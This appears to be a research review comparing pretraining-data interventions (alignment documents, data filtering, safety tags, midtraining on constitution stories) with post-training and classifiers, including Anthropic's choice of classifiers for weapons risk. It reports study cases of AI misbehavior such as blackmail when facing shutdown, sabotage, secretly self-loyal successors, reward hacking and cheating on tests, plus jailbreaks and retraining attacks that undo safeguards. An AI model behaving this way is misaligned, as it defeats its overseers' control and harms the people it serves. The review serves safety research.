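Giving safety staff a say over the data mixture is worthwhile only if changes to pretraining make models safer than later training can. Otherwise, keeping safety staff away from pretraining doesn't make models less safe. A fair test compares two models that have different pretraining data but the same post-training. The post-training should target the same behavior as the pretraining change, because otherwise the test may only show that some relevant training is better than none.

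### Documents about AI systems

Tice and colleagues tested whether models misbehave partly because their training data describes AI systems misbehaving. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then midtrained on 50 billion more. The first model had ordinary data. For the second, they filtered out text about AI with a blocklist, which removed about 9% of the pretraining documents. The third had the ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved badly, and the fourth had the same proportion of documents in which they behaved well.

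They then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The synthetic documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents. The table gives the share of misaligned answers. The last column shows results after post-training, with the models instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

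| Training data | Base model, matched questions | Base model, unmatched questions | After post-training, matched questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Most of the benefit remained after post-training, though the gap between the ordinary model and the one with aligned documents shrank from 36 points to 25. But guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary base model's 45% may reflect inconsistent behavior more than a learned tendency to misbehave.

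The effect of the documents about misaligned AI is harder to explain. They made the base model slightly worse on the matched questions, yet after post-training that model did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behavior may be easier to train out of a model that has had more exposure to it. If so, a developer can't predict how a pretraining change will affect the post-trained model from the base model alone.

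The experiment doesn't show that aligned documents in pretraining work better than post-training aimed at the same problems, because the post-training's safety examples mostly concerned dangerous requests and toxic text, while the questions concerned deception, power-seeking and similar behavior. Two ordinary models, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 2 and Olmo 3, gave misaligned answers 8% and 13% of the time with the same instruction. They differ from Tice and colleagues' models in too many ways for a controlled comparison, but they got similar scores without the aligned documents.

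The aligned documents also worked when added late in training. Tice and colleagues added them only in a run of 1 billion tokens after midtraining, with less than a tenth as much synthetic text. After post-training, that model gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, or 15% without the instruction, compared with 13% for the model that had the documents throughout. Safety staff could do such a run with a copy of the base model, so this evidence suggests that the pretraining team's agreement matters less than the name "alignment pretraining" implies.

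The pretraining changes lowered capability scores by 2 to 4 points on average across seven benchmarks, though Tice and colleagues lacked the resources for repeat runs to measure chance variation. Stories about virtuous AI characters worked much less well than documents about the situations in the test questions. The similarity between those documents and the test may explain much of the main result.

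### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI tested that possibility in March 2026. It started with a model that had finished standard pretraining and was about the size of o4-mini, one of its commercial reasoning models. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI and another on 230,000 of their documents about misaligned AI. Each set contained about 340 million tokens. A third copy skipped this step. OpenAI then post-trained all three in math, coding and question answering, including with reinforcement learning. It left out safety training, which could have strengthened or hidden the documents' effect.

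The three models ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, but the differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and all three gave far more aligned answers.

The seven chat tests were less like the documents. They included tests of compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models, deception in conversations taken from real ChatGPT traffic, and a scenario that tempts a model to blackmail someone. On five of them, it made little difference whether the documents had described good or bad AI. Aligned documents gave the better result on blackmail, while misaligned ones did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. The models trained on either kind of document did at least as well as the untreated model on every chat test, so OpenAI suspects that the documents helped by making alignment a more prominent subject, however the AI in them behaved.

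Agent tests came closest to real work. Some gave the model chances to break rules secretly, and others gave it coding problems it could pass only by cheating. The three models' average scores on these tests didn't differ significantly.

The most likely reason is that the documents taught the models what an AI does in particular situations. A model trained on many accounts of an AI choosing honesty when it designs a successor will probably choose honesty when a question describes the same situation. A coding problem with failing tests looks nothing like those accounts, and reinforcement learning had already trained the models on thousands of coding problems, which left little room for pretraining to influence their behavior. Scores on all but one of the chat tests rose during reinforcement learning, and on the tests least like the documents, reinforcement learning mattered more than which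 documents the model had seen.

This experiment is the best public evidence on how the method works in a commercial reasoning model, and it counts against using these particular documents as a ready-made safety measure. It is weaker evidence about pretraining, because OpenAI added the documents only in midtraining. The effects might have lasted longer if the model had seen the documents from the start, but the experiment can't show whether they would have. OpenAI also didn't test other kinds of document, such as explanations of the rules a model should follow, or show how the documents would interact with the safety training that a released model receives.

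### Values taught from the start

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) directly compared early and late insertion in smaller models. In about 10% of their pretraining documents, they inserted a short reflection in which an assistant comments on the text according to a written set of values. Their larger models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. One trained on the reflections throughout, and another trained on the same reflections only at the end. Both models learned from the same tokens, so the amount of safety data can't explain a difference between them.

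Every model, including an untreated one, was then post-trained on the same 300,000 conversations, rewritten to express the same values. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the fair test described above. On moral dilemmas the training did not target, the model with early reflections chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the model with late ones, and 18 points less often than the untreated model. Raising the share of safety examples in post-training from 0% to 60% had little effect on these choices.

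However, reflections inserted late worked at least as well as those inserted early against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into answering harmful requests.

At 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, early insertion was only about 4 points better than late insertion on the dilemmas. A pretraining team that tested the idea only at that size could reasonably have dropped it. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend or to predict what would happen in a model a hundred times larger.

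Minder and colleagues also didn't use reinforcement learning or test their models as agents. They measured choices by the probability a model gave to each option, because models this small often hedge when they answer freely. Their result is therefore compatible with OpenAI's. Early reflections may produce better values that reinforcement learning then wears away, or those values may last even though the effects of OpenAI's late documents did not.

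The benefit on dilemmas also depended on post-training conversations written in the same style as the reflections. Most of the benefit disappeared with ordinary conversations. To use this method, a company would need its pretraining and post-training teams to plan their data together, which is harder than getting one team to accept a filter.

Changes before post-training have repeatedly done little about one problem, emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave much more widely. Tice and colleagues found that alignment pretraining didn't prevent it. In an artificial test world, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the composition of the pretraining data and found little effect on how far the misbehavior spread.

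*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar failure with synthetic documents. Training on the documents taught a model that reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, is compatible with being aligned. The model expressed this belief even under hostile questioning, but learning to hack still made it misaligned in other ways. Adding prompts during post-training that presented hacking as acceptable worked much better.

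### Safety that survives further training

Even if pretraining changes don't make a newly finished model safer, they may make its safety harder to undo. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different pretraining data, then gave all of them the usual safety examples in post-training. Right after post-training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request in four standard tests, so the pretraining changes added nothing by that measure.

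The difference appeared when they trained the finished models a little further on school math problems. The standard model then complied with 38.8% of harmful requests and the safety-pretrained model with 8.4%. Nothing in the math problems encouraged harm, but the extra training weakened the models' refusals.

Maini and colleagues added their changes one at a time and measured compliance after the math training. Using only the safest documents raised compliance to 43.8%, perhaps because the model had never learned to recognize harmful material. Adding harmful documents rewritten with explanations of the risks lowered it to 33.6%. Adding examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons lowered it to 20%.

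The final change was to mark harmful passages with a warning tag. The developer can then steer the finished model by discarding continuations likely to lead to the tag. Compliance after the math training was about 8% when Maini and colleagues used the tags in pretraining, and about 30% when they introduced them only in post-training. The same method therefore worked clearly better when applied early.

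In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked how early such changes have to begin. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and introduced the safety data at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or not at all. Until the safety data was introduced, each model saw only safe text. With ordinary text generation, introducing the data after 20% gave the most robust refusals after the math training. When they used the tags to steer the model, introducing it at the start was best.

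Models that started on safety data earlier also saw more of it, so the experiment doesn't fully separate timing from quantity. Sam and colleagues point out, though, that more data didn't consistently make models safer. Even the latest start left 240 billion tokens of modified pretraining, so a safety team would need the pretraining team's agreement to use any of these schedules. Sam and colleagues didn't test whether a short run at the end would work as well.

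Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, studied the end of pretraining. They made copies of a partly trained model with 1 billion parameters and trained each on a different final 500 million tokens. After further training on example conversations, the copy with safety text refused no more harmful requests than the copy with web text. They then trained both to give more helpful answers, and the refusal rate fell by 32 percentage points for the web-text copy and 24 for the safety-text copy. When they instead used reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task, the rates fell by 17 and 6 points, respectively.

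The safety text had to come last, because most of the protection was gone after Lu and colleagues followed it with another 500 million tokens of web text. The effect also shrank as the safety text became a smaller share of the model's training. It was 9 points when the final window equaled about 1% of the earlier training, 3 points at 0.1%, and half a point for a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens.

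Keeping the proportion at 1% for that last model would take 40 billion tokens of safety text, about 180 times the 219 million distinct tokens in their collection. Dilution could also help explain OpenAI's result. If the o4-mini-sized model was pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, which is only a guess, OpenAI's 340 million tokens would be about 0.003% of the total.

In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the copy with safety text was better protected but also refused more harmless requests. A separate classifier detected at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were.

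A developer that controls all of a model's later training can protect refusals more easily by mixing safety examples into that training. When Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, compliance with one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Early reflections gave no clear protection, but mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought every model back to about 2%. Anthropic or OpenAI can do this whenever it trains a model further. People who download a model's parameters can also do this, but they may not know that they should, and those who want harmful answers will choose not to.

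### Removing knowledge

There is a stronger case that filtering pretraining data does something later training can't. For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after removing documents that could teach facts related to biological weapons. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A more selective filter used a classifier to recheck some flagged documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training and didn't measurably reduce the models' unrelated abilities.

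The main alternative to the filter was circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous material. The two methods did about equally well on ordinary tests of biological knowledge, so a company that only asked the finished model questions would have little reason to prefer the filter.

Filtering and circuit breaking differed greatly once someone changed the model's parameters. Further training on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of biology papers chosen to restore that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* reports that filtering was more than ten times as resistant as earlier post-training methods.

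That is a large relative gain, but the absolute barrier is still not high. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost $68 at $2 per chip-hour. An attacker who can run 10,000 steps can probably run more. Suitable documents may be harder to get, since the research collection and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtered models could also use dangerous information from other sources. When researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, these models did well on biology questions they had failed without it. Circuit breaking reduced this weakness, so filtering and circuit breaking work better together. But no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

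A model may also infer what a filter has removed. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world in which drugs cause good or bad outcomes. They kept warnings that a drug causes heart failure as a side effect, but removed text that started from heart failure and named a drug to cause it. Very small models trained on the filtered text still answered the harmful question in 31% of attacks that supplied the start of a reply. Removing every mention of bad outcomes nearly eliminated the problem but lowered accuracy on harmless questions from 73% to 54%.

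Li and colleagues had more success inserting short safety verdicts throughout the text, which cut that figure to 8% without reducing accuracy. In a more realistic test with 1.7-billion-parameter models, the verdicts also made attacks less successful. However, the researchers used verdicts in post-training too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

Maini and colleagues found that filtering made models less safe, while *Deep Ignorance* found the opposite. *Deep Ignorance* offers the plausible explanation that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents but not for general tendencies, such as being rude or complying with harmful requests. A model can't easily guess the details of a laboratory technique if the documents describing it are removed, but it can be willing to help a criminal without having seen any particular document. On this view, developers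 should filter out dangerous facts and teach good behavior by adding examples.

### Open-weight and hosted models

The benefits that look most specific to pretraining matter most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. A developer that hosts a model on its own computers can check requests, block answers and repeat safety training. The table combines the experimental results with an inference about how much each benefit would add to a developer's existing protections.

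| Benefit | Can later training match it? | Value for open-weight models | Value for hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing plain harmful requests | Yes | Little | Little |
| Refusals that survive further training | Yes, if whoever trains the model repeats safety examples | Substantial | Small |
| Lasting ignorance of dangerous facts | Not in the published tests | Substantial | Smaller, but useful if other safeguards fail |
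| Better choices in new situations | Unclear | Possibly large | Possibly large |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mainly sell access to hosted models. If their pretraining and safety teams fail to cooperate on filtering pretraining data, they lose one safeguard but can still rely on classifiers. A developer that publishes its model's parameters loses more, because it can't rely on a classifier once the model is on someone else's computer.

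The possible effect on a model's choices in new situations could matter for both kinds of model, but the evidence for it is the weakest. None of these experiments pretrained a model with more than 6.9 billion parameters on altered data, and the one test on a larger model changed only midtraining. If early insertion improves the judgment of large models, and the improvement lasts through reinforcement learning, safety staff who can't influence pretraining are missing an important way to make models safer.

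Outside researchers and developers can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same results. An outside researcher usually wants to know whether pretraining data affects behavior at all, and a fall from 45% to 9% is clear evidence that it does. A developer wants to know how much a change would add to a model that already has months of post-training. Tice and colleagues' ordinary model still gave misaligned answers 34% of the time after post-training, which leaves far more room for improvement than a developer may see in its own models.

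Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 chip-hours, or $40,000 at $2 per chip-hour, and a disappointing result would still have been worth publishing. A developer that makes the same change in its main model risks a much more expensive run. Tice and colleagues call a loss of 2 to 4 points on capability tests minimal, but a pretraining team may have worked for months to gain that much.

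A developer could narrow the disagreement by pretraining two medium-sized models, only one of them with safety documents from the start, and then putting both through its full post-training, including reinforcement learning and safety training. Unlike OpenAI's midtraining experiment, this would need a new pretraining run.

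## Why Anthropic tested a weapons-data filter and then relied on other safeguards

Anthropic's safety researchers have pretrained models from scratch on filtered data, an experiment that separating pretraining teams from safety teams is supposed to prevent. Yet to keep its released models from helping people make weapons, the company came to rely mainly on classifiers that check requests and answers. This is the best-documented case of a developer setting a pretraining method aside, so it is the best available test of whether such methods are dropped on their merits or because safety staff don't control the training run.

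### The filtering study

Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data and trained new models on what remained. They published the results as *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog in August 2025. The 11 authors include Jan Leike and Ethan Perez.

Anthropic used a classifier to score each document for how harmful it seemed, then removed every document above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more dangerous text but also removes more ordinary chemistry and biology. The researchers tried six kinds of classifier, from a simple search for listed names to Claude 3.5 Sonnet judging each document against written rules. Since they had no labeled examples, they tested most of the classifiers on documents that a model had written in answer to harmful and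 harmless science questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got an F1 score of 0.96, and a much smaller model trained for the task got 0.94. F1 combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the whole collection would have taken too much compute, so Chen and colleagues used a small classifier. For each token, training takes six operations per parameter, while reading takes two. If a classifier has n parameters and the model in training has N, reading all the training text therefore takes about n ÷ 3N as much compute as the training run. A classifier as large as the model would add a third to the compute, but one 300 times smaller would add only about 0.1%.

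Chen and colleagues also tried a two-step filter that combined the small classifier with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones in their classifier test. A safety team that could test classifiers but not pretrain models might well have chosen this filter.

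To measure the effect of the small classifier, they pretrained models in pairs, one on unfiltered data and the other on filtered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of documents. At the threshold they selected, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. A model that guessed would get 25%, so they reported the fall as a share of the score above chance:

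(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 = 33%

Each score has a margin of 0.4 points, and at the extremes of both margins the reduction ranges from 25% to 41%. The filtered model got about three fewer questions right per hundred. Assuming each model guessed whenever it didn't know the answer, the unfiltered model knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered model about 8%.

At that threshold, the filter caused no significant drop in general knowledge, chemistry and biology, math, code or prose. This result is good for the method but hard to apply to a commercial model. Chen and colleagues describe their model only as medium-sized, and even the unfiltered version contained so little weapons knowledge that a filter could remove only a little. They don't report the number of parameters or the cost, so outsiders can't tell what share of Anthropic's chips the safety researchers obtained.

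### The claim about Claude Opus 4

Anthropic may have used a weapons-data filter on a commercial model before it published the study. A forum commenter claimed, without giving a source, that the company had filtered some weapons data from the training data for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to keep the model below a risk threshold. The commenter said the result was inconclusive. If Anthropic did use the filter, the people running its most important training run had accepted a safety filter.

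The company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy such weapons. The model then needs stricter protections, known as AI Safety Level 3.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections as a precaution. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports a trial in which small groups had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Groups with ordinary internet access scored 25% on average, and those who could also use Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic's limit for an acceptable increase was 2.8 times, but it thought the result was too close to that limit to rule out the need for stricter protections.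 Opus 4 also scored 0.83 on a long virology task where anything above 0.8 counted as a sign of dangerous ability.

The first half of the claim remains unconfirmed. Anthropic says it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including removing duplicates and classification, when training the two models. "Classification" could mean a weapons filter or an ordinary spam check. Neither that description nor the account of the weapons tests mentions removing weapons data.

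Anthropic also leaves pretraining filters out of its list of protections for Opus 4. This is weak evidence against the claim, because the list covers measures for a model that might be above the threshold, while the alleged filter was meant to keep the model below it.

One test result fits the claim. Opus 4 did better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on most of the biology tests, but it beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, compared with 18 for Sonnet 3.7. A filter that removed specific facts without reducing general ability could produce this pattern. Chance could also produce it, particularly because Anthropic considers the grading of those questions unreliable.

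Even if the claim is true, Anthropic would have needed a second, unfiltered Opus 4 to measure what the filter achieved. Outsiders also can't tell whether the company used such a filter for its current models, because it describes the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in nearly the same words.

### Wei's reasons for preferring classifiers

Jerry Wei explained on X why Anthropic had decided not to use filtering to address the risk of chemical and biological weapons. *Jerry Wei Research Resume* says he has worked in alignment science and safeguards research since April 2024, so the explanation came from a member of the safety staff. He probably wrote the post in early 2026 or shortly before, because Kyle O'Brien's reply called his own August 2025 paper last year's work and said he hoped to do a further study in 2026, though perhaps not until the second half.

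Wei acknowledged that Anthropic would have less to fear from jailbreaks and stolen parameters if a model lacked knowledge of weapons. But when Anthropic removed only text directly about chemical and biological weapons, the models' abilities in those fields hardly changed. Wei didn't explain why, but a likely reason is that much of what a weapon maker needs to know is also in ordinary textbooks and research papers.

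Broader filters gave mixed results. Wei said Anthropic could have improved them with more research, but he thought success would probably require removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry data. The model would then be much less useful to scientists, and he wasn't sure the reduction in risk would be worth this loss.

His third reason was that models increasingly do their own research, so they can look up what a filter has removed. Wei added that Anthropic had also tried filtering "this kind of data" but had not gained enough assurance from it. He may have meant either search results or training documents, but only training documents are part of pretraining.

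This third reason is especially important because of how Anthropic tests its models. Participants in the Opus 4 trial could use the model's research tools, and Anthropic also gives models search tools when it tests their knowledge. The tests therefore measure what a person can achieve with everything the model can find. A filter could greatly reduce what a model learns in training and still do little to bring it below the threshold.

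This may explain why Wei was so much less positive than Chen and colleagues, even though no new experiment had contradicted them. Chen and colleagues asked whether a filter could reduce dangerous knowledge without damaging other abilities, so a reduction of a third was a success. Wei was considering whether a filter could make a much more capable model safe enough to release, and a model that kept two-thirds of its dangerous knowledge probably wouldn't be.

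Wei limited his conclusion to these weapons. He thought filtering might be worthwhile for other threats, and gave the example of research papers on AI control, the study of how to restrain models that may be trying to evade their developers. Removing those papers would affect ordinary users very little.

### How the chosen safeguards work

Anthropic calls its preferred safeguard Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that, in a test, an improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38% and needed moderately more computing power. That is a small loss for users compared with removing much of the model's knowledge of biology.

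Anthropic also had evidence that the classifiers were hard to get past. In a public challenge described in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 339 people got past an early version on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four got answers to all eight, and each needed an estimated 33 hours or more. The company warned that the classifiers on its released models are smaller and may be easier to get past, but it can often fix a weakness within 1 to 10 days.

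Anthropic can also switch the classifiers off for scientists it trusts. In February 2026 it reported that one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 such exemptions. The report listed no pretraining filter among Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological weapons, although Anthropic had redacted one section for public safety.

Classifiers can fail in ways that a pretraining data filter can't. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on conversations with its contractors for 11 months, from May 2025 to April 2026. A model pretrained on filtered data would still have lacked the filtered knowledge in every one of those conversations.

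The comparison below is partly inference, because Anthropic hasn't published a test of both safeguards on the same large model.

| Situation | Pretraining filter | Classifier on requests and answers |
|---|---|---|
| A user tricks the model into answering | The model may not know the answer | May still block the answer |
| The model finds the information online | Little help | May block the answer |
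| Somebody steals the parameters | Still works, unless the thief retrains the model | The thief can leave it out |
| The company forgets to switch the safeguard on | Still works | Fails |
| A trusted scientist needs the information | Needs a different model | The company grants an exemption |

Another forum commenter used the second row to argue against filtering in general. If a model can look up everything a perfect filter removed, the company still needs the model to decline to use that information or a classifier to block it. Either safeguard would also stop the model from answering from memory, so the filter seems to add nothing.

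The argument depends on the second safeguard always working, but the contractor conversations show that it sometimes fails. A search also takes extra steps, and each one gives a classifier another chance to detect what the user is doing. So filtering could still help as a second layer, even if Wei was right that Anthropic couldn't depend on it alone.

### Replies from people who favor filtering

O'Brien, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed Wei's account but thought it gave too little detail to change anyone's mind about filtering. He wanted to know how much harmless knowledge the models had lost for each reduction in dangerous knowledge, and whether Anthropic had used a simple word list or a multi-stage filter. He also asked whether it had tested the models with textbook questions or realistic tasks, and whether it had run all the experiments or partly extrapolated from simpler ones.

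His most specific question was about the text that replaces the removed documents. In his own experiments, replacing documents about biological threats with extra copies of general biology text had prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge. Chen and colleagues drew their replacements from a general pool, which would contain much less biology. If Anthropic's later tests also used a general pool, some of the damage to the models' scientific knowledge that Wei described might have been avoidable.

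O'Brien also proposed a way to serve scientists. A developer could pretrain one model on filtered data and copy it after midtraining. Most customers would use the original. The developer would train the copy on the removed documents and offer it only to vetted users, such as biologists who had registered in advance.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" and argues that offering one model with advanced virology and another without it would mean training two, which would be prohibitively expensive at the frontier. That argument is based on two complete training runs, but O'Brien's version needs only one and part of another. Suppose the filter removes 8% of the text and the developer mixes in an equal amount of replay data. The extra training would take about 16% as much computing power as the original run, or $12 million for a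 hypothetical flagship model that costs $75 million to pretrain. The plan would still be expensive because the developer would also have to post-train, test and run two models.

Anthropic and the research company AE Studio developed an alternative method called GRAM. It adds groups of artificial neurons to every layer of a model, one group for each dangerous subject. When the model trains on virology text, only the virology group changes, and the developer can later delete that group or keep it for trusted users. With four subjects, one training run produces a model with 16 possible configurations. In tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, GRAM removed knowledge about as well as filtering did. Anthropic has not used it in any commercial model and isn't sure it ever will.

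Newer research also gives some reason to think a filter can remove dangerous knowledge without removing too much useful science. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so the rest of a paper with one dangerous paragraph could stay in the training data. They tested this by trying to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams without a noticeable loss in biology.

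Both kinds of filter also became more effective as the models grew. This counts against a suggestion in reply to Wei that more capable models can more easily work out what a filter has removed. However, a model with 1.8 billion parameters is still very small. Medicine is also a broad subject, and removing all of it is probably easier than removing the few facts needed to turn ordinary biology into a weapon. The experiment also doesn't address Wei's concern about models that look things up.

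Other commenters thought Anthropic hadn't tried very hard. They pointed out that Wei was often making predictions, as when he wrote that better results "likely would have required" removing a great deal of science. One suspected that the company had moved to cheaper methods. Wei's remark about research effort gives that suspicion some support, but a company can reasonably stop working on a method before proving that it can't work.

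### Ownership or merit

The case is strong evidence that safety staff can get pretraining experiments done. Chen and colleagues were able to do several pretraining runs from scratch, and Anthropic later supported the work on GRAM, which changes both a model's architecture and how it learns from its data. If the company also filtered the data for Opus 4, it applied a safety method even to the main training run.

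There is also no sign that a pretraining team blocked the filter. The public arguments against it came from Wei, and his reasons would apply even at a company where one team controlled every stage. Mrinank Sharma co-wrote the filtering study and is the first author of the paper on Constitutional Classifiers, so he was well placed to compare the two methods.

But safety staff may have their own reasons to prefer classifiers. Wei co-wrote the same paper, and his team might have dropped broad filters because it expected pretraining leaders to resist any loss in science scores. Wei's concern about science is a good reason to reject a broad filter, and it is also the objection a pretraining team would be most likely to raise.

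Anthropic hasn't said who made the decision, how many people and chips it assigned to filtering after the first study, or what evidence would have justified a test on a flagship model. Rathi was affiliated with both Anthropic and Stanford, yet he and Radford used medicine as a substitute because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. This could mean that filtering was a low priority at Anthropic, or only that the project took place largely outside the company.

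The available evidence suggests that the filter's merits explain Anthropic's decision better than how responsibilities were divided between teams. Wei's reasons are specific and fit the small effect that Chen and colleagues measured, while the organizational explanation depends on conversations that may never have happened. But his reasons explain why Anthropic didn't rely on a filter alone much better than they explain why it didn't add a narrow one to its other safeguards. A narrow filter costs little to run and, at least in the published study, did no measurable harm to the model's other abilities.

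Papers on AI control would be a clearer test of the two explanations. Chen and colleagues suggested filtering out research that describes how models could deceive their developers, and Wei left that possibility open. Few customers would miss those papers. If good experiments showed that removing them made models safer and a developer still kept them, the loss of useful science could not explain the decision.

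## Safety training inserted between pretraining and post-training

Anthropic had to pretrain new models to test its weapons-data filter. Safety researchers can avoid that expense by training a finished base model on extra documents before post-training begins. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published work on this method in 2026. They may have chosen this stage to avoid depending on a pretraining run that safety staff don't control. But if the method works as well as changing pretraining itself, the separation between teams does little harm.

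### OpenAI's reason for choosing midtraining

OpenAI's researchers tested adding documents about AI behavior to midtraining because they thought developers would be more willing to adopt changes at that stage. They also thought developers could more easily check, with few resources, whether those changes do any harm before using them on an important model.

This is direct evidence that expected adoption affects which experiments safety researchers run, especially since the same researchers thought the effects of changes made earlier in training might last better through reinforcement learning. The argument that divided ownership holds back pretraining methods depends on researchers thinking this way, and at least one group at a large developer did.

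The argument also depends on team boundaries being the reason adoption is unlikely, but OpenAI's explanation doesn't show that they are. OpenAI cites the difficulty of derisking, which a company with a single training team would face too.

The researchers also had contact with senior staff. They thanked Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for discussions and comments, and the company has a Pretraining Safety team whose advertised duties cover both stages. They could have asked these people for a pretraining run, though they might not have gotten one.

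### How Anthropic changed the pretraining prior

Claude 4 resorted to blackmail in a fictional test where an AI faces shutdown. Anthropic attributed this largely to gaps in safety training, which let the model fall back on tendencies it learned in pretraining. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while the test gave the model tools and let it act on its own.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, suggest that the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories often go. They found some support for this in a test involving the sabotage of cancer research, where Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when they called the AI something other than Claude. Safety training seems to have attached good conduct partly to the character named Claude. But the model also misbehaved fairly often under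 its own name, so its departure from that character can't be the whole explanation.

If the prior was the problem, better examples of AI behavior should help, even if they had nothing to do with blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). They had a pretrained model write stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, then on a general set of chat transcripts. They trained a second copy on the transcripts alone. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less on honeypot tests, which tempt a model to do something wrong.

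The largest reported reduction in the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%, came from a bigger collection that combined stories with documents about the constitution, written in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. In a related experiment, training on more than 300 million tokens of documents and stories lowered the rate from over 60% to 25%, and adding more data was still bringing improvements at 350 million tokens.

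Training on 300 million tokens takes very little computing power. For the hypothetical flagship model that would cost $75 million to pretrain, it would take about 375 GPU-hours and cost about $750. Writing and revising the documents would probably cost more than training on them.

Anthropic also had a technical reason to use documents. When Kutasov and colleagues turned the same information into chats, the model learned the constitution's contents less well. They suggest that a model already learns facts from documents, whereas a chat full of unfamiliar claims may teach it that the assistant makes things up. This supports using documents instead of chats, but it isn't a reason to add them in midtraining rather than pretraining.

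In the same project, Kutasov and colleagues also tested ordinary post-training data, using conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Training on just 3 million tokens of these conversations cut Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehavior on three honeypot tests from 22% to about 1%. The starting models and tests differ, so this doesn't prove that training on advice works better than training on documents. It does show that being unable to change the main run didn't limit safety staff to a second-best method.

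### Reinforcement learning and production use

Kutasov and colleagues next checked whether reinforcement learning would erase the benefit. They prepared four versions of a small model in Anthropic's Claude Haiku class. One was trained only on general example conversations, and the other three were trained on documents about the constitution and then on different sets of examples. After all four went through reinforcement learning, the versions trained on documents kept their advantage on the honeypot tests, on questions about the constitution and on a broader automated assessment.

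But the reinforcement learning used only tasks meant to make the model harmless. The test therefore shows that the documents still help after more safety training, but not whether they help after months of rewarding the model for working code, which may be a greater threat to their benefit. In OpenAI's experiment, where reinforcement learning rewarded capability, most of the difference between the effects of good and bad documents disappeared. The two companies also used different documents and models, so the type of reinforcement learning may not explain the different results.

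Kutasov and colleagues accept part of this limit. They don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed scoring if training rewarded it for doing so.

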